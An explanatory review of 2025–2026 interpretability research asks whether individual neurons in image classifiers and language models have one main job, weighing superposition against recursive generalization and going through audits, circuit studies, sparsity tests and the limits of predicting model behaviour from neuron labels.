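Researchers found the last layer of InceptionV1 the hardest to read. According to 高, they thought people could understand about 5% of its neurons. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made these layers look even worse.

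Designers of later networks changed the architecture to help deep layers learn better. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such changes, keeping the model size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable. 高 reports a figure above 99% for the last layer of ConvNeXt, a newer image network.

The essay's best evidence is the comparison with another network that had the same number of neurons and the same pictures. If the old layer was unreadable because its network had too few neurons for its concepts, the other network should have had the same trouble. It didn't, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason.

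However, the retrained network isn't the one that contains neuron 55, and it could have learned different features. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons. These were growing into neighbouring concepts that made sense. This makes the explanation more plausible for the old network, but Cammarata chose the neurons and judged their growth by eye, so the interpretation may be too generous.

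The figure of 99–100% also needs to be compared with the figure for random mixtures of the retrained network's neurons. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, even random directions usually seemed to have a clear pattern. If the mixtures were nearly as readable as the neurons, the result would reflect the tools more than the neurons. The AlexNet experiment, in which random mixing removed most of the concept detectors, suggests the mixtures would be less readable.

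The last layer is also a special case. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons, enough that each class could have its own. Middle layers have no list of labels to match. Cammarata calls the retrained model broadly legible throughout, but the 99–100% figure refers to the last layer. The headline of 高's article presents it as 99% of neurons in AI.

In the corresponding layer of ResNet-50, about a tenth or more of the neurons that Dreyer and colleagues split looked clearly mixed, including the one for lipstick and wild boars, which makes the comparison awkward. Either something in that architecture still produces mixed neurons, or some of these pairs would count as related by Cammarata's standard.

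#### Less room

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range in size. If size means the number of weights, which grows roughly with the square of the width, the widest version had about 17 times as many neurons per layer as the narrowest. All the versions were broadly legible. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in the larger ones, neurons for specific kinds replaced it. Under superposition, one would expect each neuron in a smaller network to respond to more unrelated things.

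According to 高, Cammarata ran a more extreme test, cutting the layer that contains the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and training the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so all the information about the image that reaches later layers has to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were readable. One responded to curves and rings and took the place of ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two responded to round things.

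The two theories make similar predictions for curves, so this test doesn't quite decide between them. Two curves at different angles can't occupy the same spot, so they rarely interfere, and under superposition a network is also more likely to store such features together. A neuron that responds to curves and to dog ears would have separated the theories much better.

Ten neurons may also be too few for superposition to be useful. With three features present at once, the √(k/m) estimate of interference is 0.55 for ten neurons, more than half the strength of a real signal, compared with 0.17 for 100 neurons. The milder reductions in the 300-fold series are therefore more informative than the largest one.

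The same work compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. 高 reports that the learned features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that such features may be artefacts of the tool. Some may be, but Gorton's autoencoder, trained on the same layer of the standard InceptionV1, separated the "double curve" neuron into two ordinary curve detectors, each more specific than the neuron.

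### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases of apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch grows smaller branches. The researchers who studied CLIP had a similar idea about the Philip neuron, but they hadn't watched neurons develop. Cammarata now has, and describes a language-model neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

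Made-up numbers can illustrate one way this could happen. Suppose the neuron has one input for the letters "iy" and another for the idea of doing a job without hiring anyone. The weights on these inputs are 1 and 0 early in training, and 1 and 0.8 later.

| Text | Letters "iy" | The idea | Early activation | Later activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| another word with "iy" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "diy" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
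| "do it yourself" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

"Diy" activates the neuron from the start because it contains the letters "iy". If a stronger response to "diy" improves the model's predictions, training raises the neuron's weight on the idea of doing it yourself. The neuron then also responds to the phrase "do it yourself", even though training never had to link that phrase directly to the letters "iy".

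高 gives a longer chain as an illustration. A neuron first recognises rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things and then to round ones. Through the animals found in flower fields it reaches dogs, and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might think that the network had mixed them up. (They might also notice that both plants are brassicas, which is a different link altogether.)

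That second link points to the weakness of the idea. With enough steps, a chain of resemblances can connect almost anything. If every concept has 20 neighbours, three steps can lead to up to 8,000 others. So finding a path between two of a neuron's responses after training is weak evidence. Seeing "diy" appear before "do it yourself" while the model trains is much stronger evidence, because the order could have been different.

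### Where the two theories disagree

Recursive generalization and superposition both allow a neuron to respond to several things, but they differ about which things and how they got there:

| | Recursive generalization | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Things that share a neuron | each resembles another one | they rarely occur together, whether related or not |
| Training | new responses grow out of earlier ones | no intermediate step is necessary |
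| Fewer neurons | broader categories | more unrelated things in each neuron |

The first row suggests a test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which concepts are related. "Diy" and "do it yourself" often occur in the same article, so superposition would favor representing them with different neurons. Researchers could count how often the things that share a neuron occur together, and compare this with the count for randomly chosen pairs.

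It would count against Cammarata's hypothesis if a neuron acquired a second, unrelated response during training with no intermediate step, especially if later layers used both responses. The neuron in the one-layer language model that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text would be a good one to follow from the start of training.

Another would be a second circuit of the kind Cammarata and Olah thought they had found. The nearest published candidate may be the three "social security" neurons, but there the researchers added up the activations themselves. If a later layer also added them up, and blocking that sum made the model worse at handling the phrase, it would be hard to call this ordinary generalization.

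A narrow network that paired unrelated things would also be a problem, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did that. But their features were unrelated random numbers, so the networks had no broader category to use instead. They show that superposition is possible, but not what happens when a broader category is available, as it is for cars.

Evidence against superposition doesn't necessarily support recursive generalization. Cammarata's essay compares these two explanations for mixing, but there are at least two others. Mixing can improve a model's predictions even where superposition is impossible, as in the experiment of Bricken and colleagues, or it can arise from accidental collisions early in training.

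### What Cammarata leaves open

Cammarata says that if a network is knotted, there may be no alternative to methods like sparse autoencoders. The retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network that Cammarata claims to "mostly" understand. Preliminary audits of one language model suggest that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job. Cammarata asks readers to treat this figure as a rough guide, because it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Cammarata thinks why things share a neuron matters more than the exact percentage.

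It also remains unclear what combinations of neurons represent. Even if every neuron in a layer has a clear meaning, a pattern across many of them may represent something that no single neuron does. Some patterns are easy to follow, as when "pointed ears", "fur" and "facing the camera" add up to a cat. Others might have meanings that have little to do with their parts, and a list of neuron labels wouldn't reveal them. This is why readable neurons don't by themselves refute superposition, and why the CLIP researchers could label so many neurons without finding one for San Francisco.

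### Reception

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay, and an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history" (Landymore, 2026, *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*). OpenAI may have had a business interest in the work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

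Other researchers were unimpressed by the essay, according to a Newsroom America report (2026) that summarises interviews and comments published by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the "social security" study, is also unconvinced.

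"Hunch" seems fair for the claim about neural networks in general, but less fair for the retrained InceptionV1, which Cammarata has put online so that others can browse it and test its neurons themselves. Potts has a better case on the second point. If neurons are readable, researchers can skip training a second network to find features, but they still have to work out how the neurons produce an answer.

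Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 99–100% are compatible because they measure different things. Two layers of 1,000 neurons need 2,000 labels, but up to a million weights connect them, and explaining what the network does also requires accounting for those weights. Hilton's number can only be a rough judgement, since there is no agreed unit for "inner workings", but it is a useful correction to headlines about 99% of neurons.

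A neuron's label also doesn't show how much the neuron matters, as DeepMind (2018) pointed out when describing the deletion experiments of Morcos and colleagues. If nearly every neuron in a layer is readable, the readable ones can't be an unimportant minority, but researchers would still have to find out which of them a given answer depends on.

### From one image classifier to other networks

The retrained InceptionV1 is good evidence that a network can have unreadable neurons for reasons other than superposition. Researchers who find such neurons in another network should therefore consider a flaw in its design or in their tools before concluding that superposition is the cause.

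The work on InceptionV1 is much weaker evidence about what language models do. Text contains an enormous number of names, phrases and facts, most of them rare, and sharing neurons does the least harm when features are rare. Training a classifier with 1,000 classes may never create the same pressure to share neurons. Current language models also have a residual stream, which InceptionV1 lacks. Linsefors agrees that MLP neurons probably don't use superposition but expects something like it in the stream, and the experiments on InceptionV1 can't test that.

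高 reports that Cammarata, replying to questions about the essay, said that better models tend to be easier to interpret and that the approach had already worked on older and newer image networks and on transformers. Whether larger models are easier to interpret depends on how one measures it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open language models, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, so a person trying to follow one prediction would have more neurons to read.

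testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. A V label that fits pictures from ImageNet may not fit an X-ray or a diagram. For language models, the better evidence comes from studies of their own neurons, such as those of Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire and of Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic.

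## How many jobs a neuron has in current language models, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, most researchers who traced detailed circuits in language models used learned features, because they believed neurons responded to too many unrelated concepts to be useful. Few had compared the two. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

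### Circuits made of neurons

Their main test was about grammar. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. Harder sentences put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The team, from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make this choice. They compared sentences with singular and plural subjects and estimated

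influence = change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences × effect of a small change in that activation on the lead of "are" over "is"

If a neuron's activation is 2 after "The parents" and 0.5 after "The parent", and each extra unit of activation adds 0.3 to the lead, the neuron's influence is (2 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45.

The team kept the most influential neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference remained:

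faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with no circuit) / (lead in the full model − lead with no circuit)

"No circuit" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. Suppose that "are" leads by 5 points in the full model, by 1 with no circuit and by 4.6 with the circuit. The faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit's neurons at their averages. The preference should then disappear if the circuit contains everything that matters.

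About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons tested the entries of the list that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the neurons' own activations. Each entry sums contributions from thousands of neurons. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

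A better way to estimate influence closed the rest of the gap. The usual method moves an activation from one value to another in small steps and averages the effects, which is slow and gives noisy results in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead froze the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input. For example, SiLU turns a gate value of 3 into 3 × 0.953, and their method treats the 0.953 as a constant. The calculation then needs only one backward pass through the network. They used this simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

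The neurons in a small circuit can each have several jobs, and all 200 of these could do something unrelated in other sentences. The test also doesn't count any neuron that helps "are" and "is" equally, so recognising that a verb comes next may take many more neurons. The attention layers also kept working normally.

#### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment gives a better idea of what such neurons do. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons.

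They then picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had found the same six groups in a different model, using learned features.

The labels simplify what the neurons respond to. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'". The team chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, so they give little evidence of how readable the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

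To test the labels, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The top answer didn't change for the sixth group, "state".

They also tried one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions of this kind, scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases this changed the answer from the capital to the state. This experiment is more convincing than the one that turned the Golden Gate Bridge feature up to ten times its maximum, because the neuron stayed much closer to its ordinary range.

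If neurons do so well, some learned features may be copies of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) says in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce what an MLP layer computes, using more units, only a few of which are active at once.

### The 90% audit

The figure most often quoted for the number of jobs comes from Cammarata, who estimated it in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits counted the two poles of each neuron separately:

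| Verdict | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | roughly 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

By contrast, the 2023 project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, credits the difference to better tools and more modern models. If the tools made the difference, the neurons of GPT-2 XL were interpretable all along. Running the new audit on GPT-2 XL would be a simple way to check.

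The table has no row for poles with two unrelated jobs. A pole that really combines citations and Korean text would presumably be counted in the 2–4%, along with poles whose single job nobody has recognised yet.

Counting poles also gives a higher share with one main job than counting neurons does. A neuron that responds to French when positive and to tax law when negative has two unrelated jobs, but each of its poles has only one. Even if every pole had one job, a typical neuron could therefore have two. If the verdicts on a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons.

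#### The Titanic neuron

The result depends a lot on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron's strong activations are about the Titanic. Its weak ones bring in stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Some made-up counts show how this affects the verdict:

| Activations counted | Titanic | Other voyages | Steam-age technology | Share on the Titanic |
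|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% of the maximum | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Above 10% of the maximum | 150 | 90 | 60 | 50% |

If a main job has to cover 90% of the activations, the neuron has a main job at the higher threshold but not at the lower one. Someone could also describe all the activations as "travel and technology in the age of steam", which would give the neuron one job again. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things and seldom changes whether a neuron makes sense.

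The threshold can be a percentile instead of a fraction of the maximum. Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 tokens, once at 50 and otherwise below 20. A threshold of half the maximum leaves one token to examine, while taking the top 1% leaves 100.

Cammarata is somewhat opposed to standardising such choices across neurons and would rather follow each neuron's natural range. This is sensible for understanding a particular neuron, but it makes a percentage less reliable, because a researcher who can choose the range for each neuron may stop at the one where the neuron looks cleanest. Another team would also have trouble reproducing the 90% figure.

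Some of a neuron's apparent extra jobs are artifacts of the tool used to interpret it. One tool gave the Titanic neuron several unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" was the next word. The tool missed this because it considered only the text before the token. Cammarata says that a closer look at such "unrelated jobs" almost always reveals something similar, and that about 97% of the neurons in some small samples weren't arbitrary mixtures among strong activations. The essay attributes the remaining mixing mostly to recursive generalization.

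### Removing all but the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues published a more technical companion to the essay in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons of each MLP layer into groups called experts. A small component called the router chooses which few experts run on each token. This model also has a shared expert, which runs on every token.

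Together, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. For each token, the team kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss were normally 2.0, the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. The team calls the effect on the model's capabilities modest.

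An average can hide larger damage to particular abilities, as it did in the experiments that removed units from image classifiers. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where the gate and "up" values are both negative. These activations are small, so a cutoff based on strength tends to remove them. The "again" neuron in OLMo showed its most recognisable behaviour in this range.

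The team found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In ResNet-50, by contrast, most of a neuron's effect came from weaker activations. The teams measured influence differently, but part of the gap is probably real, because many neurons in a language model respond to things that are absent from most text, whereas almost any photograph contains some edges, colours and textures.

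This makes it more reasonable to describe a language model's neurons by their strong activations, but it doesn't show that those activations have one theme. A neuron that fires strongly on one token in 1,000, half of them in citations and half in Korean text, would still pass the test.

### Grouping activations by their circuits

Tigges and colleagues counted each neuron's jobs by looking at how the rest of the network uses it. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and what later neurons did with it, and worked out what the neuron was computing. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into what they call modes.

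Dreyer and colleagues also grouped activations by their causes to find virtual neurons in ResNet-50. Considering effects as well helps when a neuron's inputs look unrelated. If "password cracker" and "Gospel author" drive a neuron through different earlier neurons, but later neurons use it to predict "John" in both cases, grouping by causes suggests two modes, while grouping by effects suggests one. Researchers who use both still have to decide how much weight to give each, so the number of modes also depends on judgement.

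Most of the neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the others. The rest had a few modes that the team could tell apart. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a short description can cover what a neuron does when it matters.

One of their examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. There are at least two possible links. Both words end in "ado", and a neuron in CLIP responded to "actor" and "velociraptor", which also share an ending. Colorado also has many tornadoes, so the neuron could have come to respond to the state's weather as well as the state. If spelling is the link, one would expect some response to "avocado" and "desperado", whereas a response to Colorado hailstorms would be more likely if the link is weather.

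If 99% of the neuron's total effect concerns Colorado, it is fair to call it a Colorado neuron. But a researcher who wants to know why the model mentioned a tornado may need to look at the tornado mode in the other 1%.

### Testing the descriptions

The team also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them in ordinary language. They used several tests to check the descriptions, of which three have headline results:

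| Test | Result | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: does the neuron fire in this passage? | 95% correct | passages of random text |
| Simulation: how strongly does it fire on each token? | 73% of the damage from ablation recovered | the most that could be recovered |
| Synthesis: write text that makes it fire | stronger than any activation found | a collection of 10 billion tokens |

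In the detection test, a language model uses the description to predict whether the neuron fires in a passage. This is fairly easy with random passages, because most have nothing to do with Colorado. Passages about Utah or hailstorms would be a much better test of whether the description is precise.

Accuracy of 95% is also less useful than it sounds when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The judge will pick out 95 of the passages in which the neuron fires and 4,995 in which it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its positive answers will be right.

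The test can also easily miss a concept the neuron rarely responds to. If one in 100 of the neuron's activations is about tornadoes, a description that mentions only Colorado can lose at most about one percentage point on the passages where the neuron fires.

Simulation is harder. The judge has to predict the activation on each token, and the predictions then replace the real activations in the model. This is a better test than a correlation, because a mistake costs more where the model depends on the neuron. One can write the result as

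share recovered = (loss without the neuron − loss with predicted activations) / (loss without the neuron − lowest loss that could be reached)

The score's denominator is the most damage that could be recovered, which may be less than the total damage. For instance, if removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were recoverable, a score of 73% would mean recovering 5.84 units, or 58% of the total. The result also covers only high activations. Within that range, it is good evidence that the descriptions contain information the model relies on.

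The synthesis test does for text roughly what feature visualization does for images. No word is halfway between "cat" and "car", so instead of adjusting text gradually, an agent tries out sentences and keeps what works. Activating a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text shows that the description includes something that drives the neuron very strongly, but other things may drive it too.

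All these results depend on the text used. testingthewaters asks what the collection behind them contained, and suggests trying

- made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt
- gibberish
- tokens known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and similar documents that get special emphasis in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

This list seems good, especially since the labels for BERT's units changed so much from one collection to another. A description that works on encyclopedia articles may fail on a jailbreak, which someone has deliberately written to be unlike anything in the training data.

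### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, rather than grouping the inputs that make the neuron fire.

Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the matrix that produces token scores leaves out the effects of later layers. Shone and Dunlap therefore used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers had introduced on the Transformer Circuits Thread earlier in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text, which gives each layer one fixed way to convert a vector into the tokens that the vector makes the model more likely to produce.

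Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and describe an improved lens that mostly discards them. Any single average also hides differences between contexts. If a vector raises the score of "John" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero.

#### The "John" neuron

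The best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes "John" more likely for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel author. It does this by subtracting its output vector, so a researcher who looked up the vector without checking whether the neuron adds or subtracts it would conclude that the neuron makes "John" less likely.

The automatic description that leaves out "John" comes from the same project as the descriptions Arora and colleagues used to pick 23 neurons for the Texas circuit. They may therefore have passed over some neurons with obvious effects only because those neurons were poorly described.

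This neuron has at least two jobs if we count the subjects it responds to, since computer security and the New Testament have little in common, but only one if we count its outputs. Every neuron has only one output vector, whatever makes it fire, so counting outputs can make any neuron seem to have one job. A single output is better evidence of a single job if it is also useful each time the neuron fires, as "John" is here.

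#### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap report two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one job.

How strongly the result counts against mixed neurons depends on how a contribution is defined. A language-model neuron might fire for both cats and cars, with an output vector that makes words about both more likely. It adds the same vector whether the text is about a cat or a car. If everything in the vector counts, this neuron contributes two unrelated concepts every time it fires, and a result of 1% means such neurons are rare. If only the concept relevant to the sentence counts, the neuron contributes one concept at a time and passes the test. Under superposition, we would expect many such neurons, with other neurons cancelling the unwanted part of the vector.

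#### Layers and facts

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Earlier work had suggested instead that models represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons harder to study because researchers would have to interpret each layer separately.

The remaining objection is that no neuron holds a fact alone, since it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, which fits the idea that a model can store a fact as a combination of neurons with broader meanings. The Texas circuit also looks like this, with its neurons for Houston and for words ending in "un".

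In a companion piece, the same researchers test whether neurons are useful for safety work.

### The number of neurons per token

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. The study of 23 models by inneratom-ai repeated the test the other way round. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were dense, which means that they have no router and every neuron runs on every token:

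| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Part of that growth comes from depth, since the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number of neurons needed per layer rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

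A relative limit is also stricter for a model with lower loss. If a small model's loss is 3.0 and a large one's is 2.0, a limit of 2.9% allows 0.087 of extra loss in the small model and 0.058 in the large one. The large model therefore has to keep more of its neurons than it would under an equal absolute limit. This probably explains some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

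For the model Goodfire tested, inneratom-ai points out that exempting the shared expert from removal makes the result look sparser. Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons is 7.8%, but the shared expert's neurons all stay active too, and counting them brings the share to about 18% of the model's active neurons. If the shared expert's neurons are instead ranked with the others when choosing which to keep, the model needs 12% to stay within the same limit. That is still well below the largest Gemma 3 model's 21.5%.

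#### How much the router does

Neurons in experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. This may be due more to the router than to the neurons. If a router sends an expert only the names of months and weekdays, even a neuron with random weights will activate most strongly on a short list of related words.

To test this, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of using the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in those two models came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the same may not hold there.

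Researchers disagree about what routers sort tokens by. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), experts can take part in several subject areas, and some studies link routing to the token's identity rather than its subject.

A neuron in an expert runs only on the tokens that expert receives, so a description that is accurate for those tokens is accurate for everything the neuron does. The problem is generalising to dense models. Cammarata's audit helps because Qwen3-32B is dense, so the 90% figure for that model can't come from a router.

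Other design choices can make neurons respond to fewer unrelated concepts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP layers keep only their strongest activations. Its neurons were highly monosemantic. Extreme sparsity reduced performance, but moderately wider layers could make up for the loss. The paper also traces how compression produces polysemanticity, which is a problem for the view that a network with less room just forms broader categories, as Cammarata's smaller image classifiers did.

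### Which results conflict

The figures of 200 neurons for a grammatical choice and 286,000 for a token can both be right. The 200 only have to preserve the difference between two scores in a few kinds of sentence, while the 286,000 have to preserve the probabilities for the next token in ordinary text. A task might need only a small circuit even in a model that uses a huge number of neurons.

The title *LLMs are not already clean* suggests a direct contradiction of Cammarata's essay, but the study counted neurons and not jobs. A model could need 286,000 neurons on every token and still have one job for each. To see which tests bear on the number of jobs, imagine a neuron pole that fires strongly on one token in 1,000, half the time for citations and half the time for Korean text:

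| Test | Would it expose the mixture? |
|---|---|
| Removing weak activations | No, because both responses are strong |
| Finding a small circuit for one task | No, unless the task involves both |
| Detection against random text | No, if the description lists both |
| Audit for one main job | Yes |
| Grouping activations into modes | Yes, if their circuits differ |
| Looking for two concepts added at once | Only if the output vector promotes both |

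The audit and the paper on modes are therefore the most direct evidence, and both indicate that most neurons or poles have one main job. They aren't independent, because Cammarata worked on both.

*NeuronScope* conflicts with them most clearly. It found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but it covered only the neurons that fired most often, which may have more jobs than others. It also counted overlapping meanings, such as "Rolla" and "any town or city", separately. Cammarata would probably treat those as one main job with offshoots. Merging overlapping meanings would lower the average, but measuring by how much would require re-examining the neurons.

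The best way to resolve this would be for two teams to label the same poles independently, using the same threshold. They should also label random mixtures of neurons to check whether those look just as clean. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

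## What knowing a unit's meaning lets one predict about behaviour

Suppose the labelling study that inneratom-ai has planned confirms that about nine in ten neuron poles have one main job. Researchers would then know what most neurons respond to, but people mostly want to know what a model will do, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack. To get from "this neuron fires on text about hacking" to "the model will refuse this request", four more things have to be true:

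1. The description of the neuron also holds for inputs nobody has tested.
2. The neuron's firing affects whether the model refuses.
3. No other part of the model does the same work.
4. Combinations of units don't change the outcome.

If each of these had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true 66% of the time.

If a neuron reliably causes refusals, researchers can predict a refusal when it fires, even if other neurons can cause refusals too. But to predict that the model won't refuse when the neuron doesn't fire, they have to rule out every other possible cause of a refusal. Claims that a model is free of some dangerous behaviour are harder to support for the same reason.

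### Descriptions and rare inputs

When a neuron rarely fires, its description will mostly raise false alarms even if it is 95% accurate, as those of Tigges and colleagues were against random text. As an illustration, the table shows how much a lower false-alarm rate would help for a neuron that fires on 10 of 10,000 passages, if its description identifies 95% of these:

| False-alarm rate | Firings found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
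|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

When researchers use a neuron's description to predict which inputs will make it fire, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the neuron's own firing rate before half of the predicted firings are right. This doesn't matter much for passages they already have, because they can run the model and read off the activation.

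Checking a description against more text helps, but it can't rule out exceptions. If the description fits every firing in 10 billion tokens, exceptions probably occur fewer than 3 times per 10 billion tokens. In a popular model that processes a trillion tokens, there could still be up to 300 exceptions, and the number could be higher if its users write different kinds of text from those the researchers tested.

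testingthewaters questions this assumption, arguing that a theory is valuable for what it predicts in new situations rather than for explaining familiar ones. One such situation is a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet, which no dataset can contain. testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation lets us predict more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

Many correct labels would fail this test. If a Colorado neuron fires on a question about Denver, we can predict that the model will write about Colorado, but we could have predicted that from the question alone. The typographic attacks on CLIP do better, because hardly anyone would guess from a photograph of a poodle covered in dollar signs that a classifier would call it a piggy bank.

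### Pushing a unit to see what happens

A neuron may have no effect on the behaviour in question, even if its description is perfect. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the neuron's activation or by adding its output vector to the residual stream, but the result is easy to misread.

The *Neuron Persona Library* is an online collection of Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when the output vector of a single MLP neuron is added or subtracted. It covers all 442,368 of the model's MLP neurons. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it claimed to be a smallpox virus when the vector of neuron 271 in layer 7 was added.

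The evidence that this neuron controls the model's identity is limited. Each added vector was between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as the whole residual stream typically is at that point, which is probably far more than one neuron ever contributes in ordinary use. The replies are also somewhat unstable, since about a third of those under strong steering changed when the makers changed only which requests the computer processed together. Still, 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared when the makers reran them in three such arrangements. So most of the clear personas seem to be real effects, but like the Golden Gate steering they were produced at unnatural strengths, and the project used only one question.

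A neuron's or feature's connections may predict its influence on behaviour better than its label does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in May 2026, in the same series of updates as Ayonrinde and Lindsey, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

#### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Interventions at ordinary strengths can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the activations x, 0 and x, and

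output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 follows the input, but nothing reads it. Unit 2 is always zero. Unit 3 does all the work.

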